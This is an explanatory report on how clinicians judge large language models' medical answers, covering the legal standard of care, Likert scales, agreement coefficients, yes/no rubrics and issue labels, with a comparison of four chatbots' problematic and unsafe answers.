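# How clinicians judge the medical answers of large language models: rating scales, issue counts and clinical acceptability

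## What does it mean to judge an AI answer against the standard of care?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write replies to questions and instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. People use the chatbots to ask about a rash, get a second opinion on a diagnosis or turn consultation notes into a letter.

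Researchers ask clinicians to judge the medical answers of language models because a patient or doctor may act on them. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies that did so. Support for clinicians' decisions, such as suggested diagnoses and treatments, made up 28.1% of the tasks, medical education and exams 24.8%, patient education 19.6% and medical question answering 15.0%. One study can cover several of these tasks. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, had 15 clinicians judge replies to patients' questions on Reddit, answers to pharmacists' continuing-education questions, health images and videos, and letters to a primary care physician that the models wrote from an oncologist's case notes.

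### From exam scores to clinicians' ratings

A multiple-choice medical exam is easier to score, since a computer can mark it. But Yang and Ko (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, point out that tests with predefined correct answers miss much of what makes advice suitable for the situation and usable. A worried parent doesn't supply a list of possible answers, and may not mention the fact that decides what to do. Tam and colleagues make a similar criticism of automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference text. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still give the wrong dose.

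Clinicians' ratings began to appear in December 2022, when *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* introduced Med-PaLM, a medical model from Google, and reported how clinicians had judged its written answers. A few months later, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) drew wide attention. The study took 195 patients' questions at random from Reddit, where physicians had already replied, and put them to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Health professionals then compared the two replies, with three evaluations per question. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations and rated 78.5% of the chatbot's replies good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians'.

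That is a large gap, but more than three quarters of the physicians' replies fell short of "good", so the chatbot was being compared with a low standard. The replies were short public posts to strangers, quite different from what the same doctors would do for their own patients. In August 2025, Cornelisse and colleagues put 50 newer questions from a Reddit medical forum to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the physicians' replies only as examples, not as a benchmark of physician performance. The type of question matters too. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals asked about complex drug treatment, and the share of replies with factual errors was three to eight times higher for ChatGPT than for physicians.

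Ayers and colleagues asked which reply was better. Judging whether a reply is good enough to act on requires a standard that does not depend on the quality of the other reply. Medicine and the courts already use one, the standard of care.

### The standard of care in law

A 2026 white paper for surgeons, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, defines the standard of care in the usual way, as what a reasonably competent member of the same specialty would have done for the patient in a comparable situation. A malpractice claim requires both a departure from that standard and a resulting injury. Clinicians who rate AI answers judge only whether there is a departure, so an answer can fall below the standard even if no patient ever reads it.

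For much of the twentieth century, American courts judged competent care by custom, meaning what physicians in good standing ordinarily did. The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington case. Ophthalmologists did not routinely screen patients under 40 for glaucoma because the risk at that age was about one in 25,000. A 32-year-old woman went unscreened and lost her sight, and the court found negligence even though the defendant had followed the specialty's usual practice.

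In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law, according to Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025). The institute is an association of judges, law professors and practising lawyers, and courts often cite its "restatements" of the law. Section 5 changes the test, defining reasonable care as the level of care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in a comparable situation. Drawing on the official commentary, *Regarded as Competent* (Nikolic, 2026) explains that custom used to be the standard itself and is now evidence of it. The restatement does not go as far as *Helling*, because the judgement still belongs to the profession and a plaintiff normally needs an expert witness to show that care fell short.

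A restatement binds no court until a state adopts it. New Jersey's model instructions measure a physician against the knowledge and skill that the average physician normally has and uses, and New York's highest court has called custom the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Peters (2024), by contrast, argues in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that the restatement mostly caught up with the law, since nearly half the states had already abandoned the custom-based test. Peters, who advised the drafters and favours the change, concedes that confusing language in many states makes a precise count virtually impossible. The law is clearly moving away from custom, but the current standard depends on the state.

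This legal distinction matters in practice because customary care can differ greatly from competent care. Peters gives the example of diabetes. Fifteen years after a major study had shown the value of strict glucose control, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests. A chatbot that reproduced common practice in those years would have met a standard based on custom while giving poor advice. Clinicians who rate an answer today have to decide, usually without instructions, whether to compare it with what their colleagues do or with what they should do.

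The standard of care requires competence, not the best possible care. Section 5 counts the resources available in the particular setting among the relevant circumstances, so a small clinic does not breach the standard by lacking a university hospital's equipment. More than one course of action can also be competent. American law protects an approach that a respectable minority of physicians accepts, even if most would do something else, so a rater who fails an answer only because "I would have done it differently" is applying a stricter test than a court would. How far that protection should extend is unsettled. Nikolic criticizes the restatement for giving little guidance on cases where a respectable group still accepts a practice despite good evidence against it.

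Meeting the standard of care is different from agreeing literally with a guideline. Under Section 6, compliance with an authoritative guideline can support a finding that care was adequate, but departure from one cannot by itself prove a breach. The drafters reason that guidelines often recommend more than competence requires and may capture only one of several acceptable approaches. The American Academy of Pediatrics guideline *Evaluation and Management of Well-Appearing Febrile Infants 8 to 60 Days Old* (Pantell, Roberts and Adams, 2021) states that its recommendations do not "serve as a standard of medical care".

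### Three ways to turn the standard into a test

A court can spend days hearing experts from both sides on one decision, but a rater with 200 answers to judge needs a simpler question. Studies have used three. From here on, this report calls an answer clinically acceptable when raters judge that it meets the standard of care under the study's stated rule.

The most direct rule is to compare the answer with what a board-certified physician (one who has passed a specialty board's assessment) would write to the same patient. Draelos and colleagues base their "acceptable" label on such a comparison. This rule stays close to the legal definition, but the rater usually has to imagine the physician, and a demanding rater will imagine a demanding one. Using a real physician's reply, as Ayers and colleagues did, avoids this problem but creates the one described above, because the standard is then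 only as high as the quality of that reply.

When raters judge whether an answer agrees with a guideline, or more loosely with scientific consensus, they all have the same reference to check against, which should make their verdicts easier to reproduce. But guidelines do not cover every patient, they differ between countries, and a mismatch does not show that the advice was incompetent, for the reasons given in the restatement.

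Raters who weigh benefit against harm focus on what would probably happen to someone who followed the answer, rather than on its text. The NOHARM benchmark uses ratings of this kind. A harmless departure from a guideline can pass such a test, while advice that follows the guideline can fail if the usual course is dangerous for that particular patient. However, raters have to estimate probabilities that nobody has measured.

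These rules can lead to different judgments of the same text, as they did with Med-PaLM in 2022. Clinicians judged that about 93% of its answers agreed with scientific consensus and that 6.0% were potentially harmful, compared with 6.5% of answers written by clinicians. By both measures the model looks as good as a doctor. But the clinicians who rated the answers also found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's, compared with 1.4% of those written by clinicians. Since 93% and 18.7% add up to more than 100%, at least one Med-PaLM answer in nine must have both agreed with the consensus and contained inappropriate or incorrect content, so quoting either figure alone would be misleading.

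### An example: the baby with a fever

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a baby's fever and does not give the baby's age. The answer is warm and well organised. It explains that fever is usually a sign of the body fighting an infection, suggests fluids and a fever medicine dosed for the baby's weight, and recommends calling a doctor if the fever lasts. Every sentence is true, but the answer leaves out that a baby under three months old with a fever needs emergency care, even if the baby seems well.

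Any competent pediatrician would tell parents to seek medical help immediately for a fever in a very young baby. The American Academy of Pediatrics, in *Fever and Your Baby*, tells parents to call the pediatrician immediately if a baby of three months or younger has a rectal temperature of 38°C (100.4°F) or higher, even without other signs of illness. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, classes babies under three months with that temperature as high risk, and asks staff who assess them by telephone to have a professional see them in person within two hours.

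The reason is the risk of infection of the blood or of the lining of the brain. Umana and Waterfield (2025), in *Prevalence of Invasive Bacterial Infection Among Febrile Infants*, followed 1,821 feverish babies up to 90 days old who came to hospitals in the UK and Ireland, and 67 (3.7%) had such an infection. Even among babies 28 days old or younger who appeared well to clinicians, 4.5% had one. These figures leave out babies whose parents kept them at home, so the risk for all feverish babies may be lower, but a risk near this size is enough to make the warning essential.

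Under the first rule, comparison with what a board-certified pediatrician would write, the answer fails because that pediatrician would ask the baby's age or give the warning unprompted. Under the second, agreement with a guideline, the result depends on how the rater checks. A rater who looks for sentences that contradict the guideline finds none and passes the answer, but one who looks for guidance that the answer omits fails it. Under the third, benefit against harm, the result depends on which baby the rater has in mind. The advice is sound for a ten-month-old, but the parent of a three-week-old may lose critical time.

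The answer would be even harder to judge against guidelines if it also recommended taking the temperature rectally. The American Academy of Pediatrics calls that the most reliable method for infants, but NICE advises against using it routinely in children up to five. An American rater and a British rater could each consult a national authority, mark the recommendation differently, and both be right.

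The missing warning is an error of omission because the answer leaves out something the standard of care requires. An error of commission is the inclusion of something false, outdated or harmful. For example, the answer would have made one if it had said that a fever that comes down with medicine is nothing to worry about, since NICE tells clinicians not to use the response to fever medicine to separate serious from minor illness. Omissions are harder to catch than errors that appear in the text, because the rater has to know what should have been there, and the parent who asked the question is the person least likely to know.

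### What raters record

Raters record their judgement in one of three basic forms. A Likert rating is a score on a short ordered scale with a verbal label on some or all points, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Yang and Ko reviewed 71 studies and found that five-point scales were common, generally with panels of five raters or fewer. A rater who likes the clear writing and correct facts in the fever answer might give it a 4. A yes/no verdict records only whether the answer is acceptable, and here the same rater might well say no. An issue label identifies the specific problem, in this case one omission that could cause severe harm, so unlike the other two forms it shows a developer what to repair.

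Whatever form the rating takes, it matters whether raters know who wrote the text. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated Ayers and colleagues' comparison using a large group of online participants. They rated a reply as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it, regardless of who had, and gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies attributed to a physician. These participants were members of the public, and clinicians may be less influenced or may be biased the other way. The usual precaution is blinding, which means hiding the source from the rater, but the replies often still reveal it. Cornelisse and colleagues hid the model's name from their raters but acknowledge that some answers mentioned it, and the chatbot replies in the empathy study had a recognisable style, with more structure, more validation and more praise for seeking help.

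Finally, one clinician's verdict might be peculiar to that clinician, so studies often have several people judge the same answers and report how well they agree. The plain percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random will still agree on 82% of them. An agreement coefficient is a number that corrects for chance agreement or measures the raters' consistency in a related way. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means the raters did no better than chance or showed no consistency.

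## How do rating scales turn a clinician's judgement into a number?

A rater might give the fever answer a 4 for clear writing and correct facts but a 2 for completeness, if the form includes a question about completeness and the rater notices the missing warning. The published number therefore depends on choices researchers make before any clinician starts reading: which qualities to score, what each point on the scale means, what to show the rater and how to combine the scores.

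### Which qualities to score

Researchers usually call each rated quality a dimension. Tam and colleagues sorted the dimensions in the 142 studies they reviewed into 17 kinds under five headings. The headings, whose initials spell the framework's name, QUEST, cover the quality of the information, signs of understanding and sound reasoning, the style of expression, safety, and the reader's trust. Yang and Ko used six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency.

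A scale's label is a poor guide to what raters judged. Yang and Ko found that "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity depending on the study, and five of the 71 studies they reviewed gave no definitions. Even "accuracy" varied, covering factual correctness in 45 studies and agreement with guidelines or the medical literature in 12. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) deals with this ambiguity by splitting accuracy into four separately defined parts, each of which can become a single Likert item.

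Rating forms often leave out safety. Only 12 of Yang and Ko's 71 studies had raters judge whether an answer could cause harm, and only one had them judge whether it gave appropriate warnings. On most of these forms, a rater who noticed the danger in the fever answer could at most have marked it down for completeness.

Rating more dimensions tires clinicians and takes more of their time, which is expensive. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, started with six dimensions for an automated grader and cut them to three for their ten psychiatrists, dropping clarity and merging "nuance" into completeness. The reduction is sensible, but a low completeness score can then mean either that the answer skipped part of the question or that it sounded too certain.

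### What each point means

Five-point scales were the most common, used in 24 of Yang and Ko's studies, but others had three, four, six, ten or twelve points. Another 23 studies used scoring rules that the researchers had written themselves. Only two used a standard, validated questionnaire such as DISCERN, which assesses written health information.

Some scales measure agreement with a statement. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated "I would trust this response in a real medical context" from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Other scales measure quality directly, from very poor to excellent. Both kinds have fairly clear end points, but the points in between are harder to use, and raters in several of the studies that Yang and Ko reviewed had difficulty telling adjacent points apart. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated an emergency triage tool on 13 dimensions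 with a six-point scale. They gave exactly the same score 48.7% of the time and came within one point of each other 88.8% of the time. A one-point difference matters if the pass mark falls between the two scores, because one score then counts as acceptable and the other does not.

The usual remedy is to write an anchor for each point, a short description of what an answer must look like to earn that score. One of the forms Tam and colleagues collected has good anchors for how much a model's replies vary when someone repeats the question. A 1 means that only the wording or layout differs, a 2 means that the content differs in ways that do not matter to the patient's question, a 3 means that some differences do matter, and a 4 means that the replies contradict each other. Two raters working separately could apply that scale and mostly agree. Yang and Ko recommend such anchors, together with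 sample answers for each score and a practice round. Tam and colleagues found that few studies reported giving their raters such instructions.

It is hard to define the points on a rating scale when the quality being rated is vague. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated computer-written health summaries. Their agreement coefficient was 0.65 for relevance but slightly below zero for whether the summary was "justifiable". The paper attributes the low agreement to physicians' individual thresholds for justifiable reasoning, but the vagueness of the word may contribute just as much.

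### What the rater sees

Clinicians cannot judge whether advice suits a patient they know nothing about, so Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave their raters the patient's history and glucose charts along with each question. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* concerned continuous glucose monitoring, in which a sensor under the skin records a diabetic patient's glucose day and night. Raters saw the model's and clinicians' answers to each question together, so each score was probably in part a comparison with the other answers.

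During the rating, Guo and colleagues also clarified two of their dimensions. They told raters to judge "guideline adherence" by consistency with good practice, even when an answer cited no guideline. They also told them not to mark down an explanatory answer on "actionability" when the question did not call for next steps. Both clarifications are reasonable, and they show that a written definition can leave a lot open to interpretation, even for senior specialists.

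The other decision at this stage is whether to blind raters to the source of the answers, and many papers don't report it. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported that raters did not know the source, 20 reported that they did, and 80 gave no information. Blinding can also be partial. Hish and colleagues told their psychiatrists that language models had written all the answers, but not which model wrote each one. This prevents favouritism between the models but does not address a general distrust of AI.

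### Four rating forms compared

| Form | Raters | What they score | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Health professionals | Overall quality, with a separate item for empathy | Five points |
| Med-PaLM | One clinician per answer, plus a lay panel | Twelve separate questions for clinicians; helpfulness and actionability for lay readers | Three levels for correctness and harm |
| Guo and colleagues | Three diabetes clinicians per answer | Six dimensions and a safety flag | Five points; three levels for the flag |
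| Hish and colleagues | Ten psychiatrists | Accuracy, completeness and safety | Disagree, unsure, agree |

With a single overall score, such as the quality rating in Ayers and colleagues' study, the clinician decides how much each strength and fault of an answer counts. This is quick, and it is how clinicians judge a colleague's letter. But the score doesn't show what the clinician considered, or whether two raters who both gave a 3 had the same complaint.

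In 2022, Med-PaLM's developers asked clinicians separate questions about each answer instead of asking for one overall score. The questions covered scientific consensus, missing content, the likelihood and severity of harm, and whether the answer contained "any evidence of correct reading comprehension". Five people in India without medical training judged whether the answers were helpful and actionable. This division is sensible because lay readers know whether an answer helps them but usually cannot know whether it is correct. A single score would have hidden that some Med-PaLM answers agreed with the consensus but still had inappropriate or incorrect content.

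The form in the glucose-monitoring study combines averaged ratings with a separate safety flag. Between November 2025 and February 2026, clinicians scored answers from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and answers from other clinicians, for clinical accuracy, guideline adherence, actionability, personalization, clarity and empathy. The overall quality score is the average of these six ratings. The safety flag is 0 for no concern, 1 for a minor concern that needs revision before clinical use, and 2 for unsafe or clearly contraindicated advice. Keeping the flag out of the average was the right decision, because a high average can hide a serious fault. An answer with a 1 for clinical accuracy and a 5 for everything else has an overall score of 4.3, which looks excellent. The flag is also a more direct judgement of clinical acceptability than the overall score, since a 1 or a 2 means the answer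 should not be used as written.

The psychiatrists' three-point form is the easiest to fill in, but its middle score, 2 ("unsure"), describes the rater rather than the answer. A psychiatrist who doesn't know the evidence will give a 2, and so will one who knows it well and finds the answer borderline.

### Why a mean misleads

Suppose several clinicians score 100 answers from each of two systems, and the researchers settle on one score per answer. System A gets a 4 on every answer, while system B gets a 5 on 75 answers and a 1 on the other 25. Both systems average 4.0, but if the pass mark is 3, system A passes on all of its answers and system B on only 75% of them. A patient who uses system B therefore has a one in four chance of getting an answer that clinicians rated very poor.

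Researchers also need to justify the pass mark. If only a 5 counts as a pass, none of system A's answers pass, while 75% of system B's still do. Researchers who choose the pass mark after seeing the scores can therefore decide which system comes out ahead.

A mean can hide the same kind of split in real data. Hish and colleagues report that ChatGPT's answers, generated in mid-2025, had a mean completeness score of 2.22 on the three-point scale, just above "unsure", and that the psychiatrists agreed that the answer was complete in 56.3% of ratings. These two figures imply that about 9% of the ratings were "unsure" and about 34% were "disagree", so the mean was closest to the option that the psychiatrists chose least often.

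Researchers also have to combine the raters' scores to get one score per answer. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) does this in two ways. One is to add up the three raters' scores, which gives a careless rater as much weight as the others. The other is to use MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is and which label is most likely to be correct. A model like MACE estimates reliability mostly from how much each rater disagrees with the others, so it could give less weight to the one clinician who spotted a danger the rest had missed.

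### Steps of unequal size

The tie between systems A and B also depends on treating a drop from 4 to 1 as exactly three times as large as a rise from 4 to 5, because system B scores one point higher than system A on 75 answers and three points lower on 25. If 4 means "good" and 1 means "very poor, possibly dangerous", most patients would say the drop is far more than three times as large, which would make system A better.

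Scores on a Likert scale have an order but no fixed distances between them. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that replacing the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would lose no information, although the averages would change. A rater may move readily from 3 to 4 but save the 5 for something exceptional. Syiem and Velloso cite earlier work showing that treating such scores as ordinary measurements can hide real differences, produce false ones and even reverse the order of two groups.

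Medical researchers often analyse ratings as if the points on the scale were equally spaced. The t-test, which compares averages, was the most common test in Tam and colleagues' review. Guo and colleagues say they treated their ratings as approximately continuous, which they describe as common practice. This is defensible, though statisticians still debate it, when the score is an average of several items, as their overall score is. There is much wider agreement against doing it for a single item such as clinical accuracy. As a check, Guo and colleagues also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which many people regard as safe for ordered data. Syiem and Velloso note that this test starts by subtracting one score from another, so it also relies on the distances between scores. The gap in the glucose-monitoring study was large enough that a different method would probably not change which side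 came out ahead, but it could in studies with smaller gaps.

The cumulative logit model uses the order of the scores and makes no assumption about the distances. It supposes that each rater has a continuous impression of the answer's quality, which nobody can observe, and that thresholds cut this impression into the points of the scale. For a five-point scale, it can take this form:

log [ P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k) ] = θₖ − βx + s

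- Y is the score that a rater gives to an answer.
- k is a point on the scale below the top, so 1, 2, 3 or 4.
- P(Y ≤ k) is the probability that the score is k or lower, and P(Y > k) the probability that it is higher. The left-hand side is therefore the logarithm of the odds of scoring k or lower.
- θₖ (theta) is the threshold between k and the next point up. The data determine all four thresholds, which need not be evenly spaced.
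- x is 1 for answers from the system under test and 0 for answers from the system or clinicians it is compared with.
- β (beta) is how much better the tested system's answers are on the hidden scale of quality. If it is negative, they are worse.
- s is the rater's strictness, positive for raters who score lower than average and negative for lenient ones.

Suppose that a rater of average strictness gives the comparison answers a 1 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 15%, a 3 in 25%, a 4 in 30% and a 5 in 20%. Each threshold is the logarithm of the odds of getting that score or lower. For a score of 1 the odds are 10 to 90, so the first threshold is −2.2. The others are −1.1, 0 and 1.4, so the last gap is wider than the first two. Now suppose that the tested system is better by β = 1. Subtracting 1 from each threshold and converting back to percentages gives 4%, 7%, 16%, 33% and 40% for scores of 1 to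 5. The share of answers scoring 3 or above rises from 75% to 89%, which is more useful to a hospital than knowing that the average score rose by 0.6 points.

The model has a single β, so a better system must be better at every threshold. A single shift can't produce the difference between systems A and B, because B has more 5s than A and also more 1s. Researchers can fit more flexible versions of the model, but they should look at the full spread of scores first.

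An analysis can also reintroduce the assumption of equal distances by accident. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) fits a cumulative logit model with a term for each participant, much like the one above, but the outcome is the rating of the language model's answer minus the rating of the therapist's, on a scale from −4 to 4. Subtracting the ratings before fitting the model treats the difference between a 5 and a 4 as equal to the difference between a 2 and a 1.

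### Ceilings and halos

A ceiling effect occurs when so many answers get the top scores that the scale can no longer separate good ones from better ones. The problem grows as models improve. In the glucose-monitoring study, the median score for the AI's answers was 4 or 5 on every dimension. When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, much of the remaining variation comes from small differences in raters' habits, and some agreement coefficients fall however skilled the raters are. Asking harder questions helps more than adding points to the scale, because raters already struggle to tell adjacent points apart.

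A halo effect occurs when a rater's opinion of one quality affects their score for another, as when a rater likes an answer's tone and gives it a higher score for accuracy. Long, neatly formatted answers seem most likely to produce this effect. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians chose between answers from different models, and the ones they preferred had a median of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the ones they rejected. When the analysis took other features of style into account, length no longer mattered, but bold text and lists still did. Clinicians may therefore have preferred the longer answers for their layout rather than their length. In the glucose-monitoring study, the AI's answers were also longer than the clinicians'. Guo and colleagues adjusted for word count and found that length did not explain the AI's higher scores, but this adjustment can't rule out an effect of structure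 or polish.

Raters' opinion of one quality does not always affect how they score the others. The psychiatrists in Hish and colleagues' study rated the longer answers complete more often than ChatGPT's short ones, but accurate slightly less often. A longer answer can also deserve a higher score, since it has room for a warning that a shorter one leaves out. This makes the halo effect hard to measure, because adjusting for length may also remove some real differences in quality.

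### Whole answers or single sentences?

Having raters judge one sentence at a time may reduce the influence of their general impression of an answer. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 answers to 100 questions that patients had typed into a health app. Each question had a reference answer by physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The study hired six physicians through a freelance website and had three of them rate each answer. The six had between 3 and 15 years of experience with patients, but their specialties included pathology and radiology, while the questions came from primary care.

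Each physician used both methods, at different points in the study. For a whole-answer rating, they used a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that the answer was correct, relevant and informative about risks. For a sentence-by-sentence rating, they answered the same questions about up to six sentences, chosen at random and highlighted in the text. They could consult the researchers' codebook of definitions and examples at any time.

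Before calculating agreement, Bologna and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to three points by merging "agree" with "partially agree" and "disagree" with "partially disagree". They also tried turning the sentence ratings into one yes/no verdict per answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, and as communicating risks if any sentence mentioned a risk.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence (two ways of scoring) |
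|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

Rating an answer sentence by sentence, rather than as a whole, seems to improve agreement on correctness, where a rater can check one claim at a time. It reduces agreement on relevance, which is a property of the whole answer. Neither method produced good agreement on risks. Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because raters have to work out what the answer should have said, and propose trying checklists of risks.

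Rating only three sentences instead of six brought the time down to about that of a whole-answer rating, and the results correlated strongly with the six-sentence ratings (above 0.8). The physicians were as confident rating sentences as rating whole answers, though they found the sentence instructions harder to follow.

The agreement figures need careful interpretation, however, because they are values of Randolph's kappa. Bologna and colleagues chose it because they considered it better at capturing agreement among experts than the more common Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from how often the raters used each option, whereas Randolph's assumes that someone guessing would use every option equally often. When almost all the answers are good, Fleiss' kappa can fall close to 0 even though the raters nearly always agree, and Randolph's kappa avoids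 this problem.

Randolph's kappa has the opposite fault, because it can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random agree on 82% of them. Fleiss' kappa is about 0 for this pair, as it should be, but Randolph's kappa is 0.64 if the question is yes/no and 0.73 if there is a third option that neither rater uses. In the sentence-by-sentence ratings, the average correctness score across the three sources was about 0.97 out of 1. Raters who marked 97% of answers correct at random would get a Randolph's kappa of around 0.9, which is what the physicians got. There were hardly any incorrect answers to find, so this figure can't show that the physicians were able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, though it doesn't mean they were guessing.

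The two methods also disagreed about who wrote the best answers. When raters judged whole answers, the physicians' own answers scored 0.78 for correctness, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they judged each sentence separately, the physicians' answers scored 0.99. The physicians' answers were the shortest of the three, and Bologna and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which raters mistook length for substance. That may well be part of the reason, but raters may also have marked down the physicians' whole answers for what they left out, which they couldn't do when rating one sentence at a time. Every sentence in the fever answer is true, so it would get a perfect sentence-by-sentence score for correctness. It would probably pass on risks as well, since "call a doctor if the fever lasts" mentions one.

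### Replacing the scale with yes/no questions

Another remedy is to replace the scale with yes-or-no questions. Mallinar, Heydari and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, using a larger number of precise questions in place of broad Likert items. To keep the list from taking too long, they used only the questions relevant to each case. In tests on diabetes, heart disease and obesity, both expert and non-expert raters agreed with each other more than they did on Likert items, and the rating took about half as long.

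Later work supports this less directly. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an AI grader that used yes/no criteria matched the scores of six experts far better than one that scored by general principles, with an agreement coefficient of 0.88 against 0.29. Clinicians may gain less from such criteria because they bring more judgement of their own to a vague question. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared case-specific checklists with general 1-to-5 ratings of simulated consultations. A second actor played the same patient in only ten cases, but in those the checklists tended to rank the doctors and AI systems more consistently than several of the general ratings did.

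Yes/no questions cover only what their writers thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to questions from three medical benchmarks and planted a single error in each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. An AI grader scored both versions against the benchmarks' own criteria, and the score often did not change. In one example, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

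A clinician would be more likely than an AI grader working through a list to notice a dose like that. But if the form has no question about the dose, the clinician has nowhere to record it. Farrow and colleagues found that adding criteria for known types of error helped, but only with errors specified in advance.

Yes/no questions also fail to capture degree. An answer that says "see a doctor soon" and one that says "go to the emergency department now" may both earn a yes for recommending medical care, though only the second is good enough for a three-week-old with a fever. A simple count of yeses also gives a missing greeting the same weight as a missing warning. Assigning weights brings back the judgement about relative importance that the yes/no format was supposed to avoid. Longer answers still have an advantage, and *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language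 models* (2026) points out that they have more chances to satisfy the criteria on a list. The benchmark's developers asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same cases and used the results to adjust every model's score for length. They caution that the adjustment does not remove the influence of length, partly because a model told to write more also changes the content of its answers.

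## How do clinicians label and count the problems in an answer?

Clinicians who label issues search the answer for problems, mark each one and record its type, rather than working through prepared questions. The marks give an issue count, which is either the number of issues per answer or the share of answers with at least one. This count depends on which problems the form has a label for, how much text each mark covers and how thoroughly each clinician reads, even though it looks more objective than an average rating of 3.8.

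### Five labels for 888 answers

In late 2024, Draelos and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) put 222 medical questions to four chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Newer models have since replaced all four. The questions, which make up the HealthAdvice dataset, seek advice on internal medicine, women's health and children's health, and are common enough for search engines to suggest them. They include how to treat hypothermia and what to do if a child swallows a penny. Only one physician judged the four answers to each question.

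The physician rated each answer from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) and also called it acceptable or problematic. An acceptable answer is one that holds up against what a board-certified physician would write. If an answer was problematic, the physician could mark any of five issues:

- Unsafe. GPT-4o suggested shaking a child's head gently to get playdough out of an ear, which could injure the head or neck.
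- Includes problematic content, such as a false statement, dangerous advice or false reassurance. Gemini's answer told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, though herpes is often fatal in infants.
- Missing important information. Llama's answer about a suicidal child did not recommend the emergency department if the child was actively suicidal.
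- Missing history taking, meaning that the answer went wrong because the chatbot asked nothing about the patient. All four answered a question about bleeding in pregnancy without finding out how far along the pregnancy was.
- Poor writing.

Problematic content is an error of commission, and the two "missing" labels cover errors of omission. "Unsafe" instead describes the possible consequence of a fault, so it can apply together with any of the other labels. The five totals therefore can't be added to get the number of separate problems.

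Draelos and colleagues let physicians use the history-taking label only when the chatbot's failure to ask questions had made the answer problematic. The chatbots almost never asked a question before answering, so a label for that alone would have applied to nearly all 888 answers. The rule keeps the label informative, but it also makes the label depend on the physician's overall verdict, so a lenient physician will use it less.

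| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating (1 to 5) | 4.02 | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| Problematic answers, of 222 | 48 (21.6%) | 61 (27.5%) | 70 (31.5%) | 96 (43.2%) |
| Unsafe answers, of 222 | 11 (5.0%) | 17 (7.7%) | 30 (13.5%) | 29 (13.1%) |
| Unsafe share of problematic answers | 23% | 28% | 43% | 30% |

The unsafe count for Gemini comes from working backwards from the study's significance tests, which fit 17 and no other number.

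### Similar ratings, different risks

GPT-4o's mean rating was 0.37 points higher than Llama's, and a gap at least that large would be unlikely if there were no real difference between the models (p = 0.0005). But physicians marked 30 of GPT-4o's answers unsafe and 29 of Llama's, so choosing the model with the higher rating would not have reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Claude and GPT-4o did not differ significantly in their ratings (p = 0.14) or their shares of problematic answers (p = 0.11). However, GPT-4o's rate of answers labelled "unsafe" was more than twice Claude's (p = 0.011). GPT-4o's ratings also varied the most of the four chatbots, as one would expect from a chatbot that usually answers well but occasionally gives dangerous answers.

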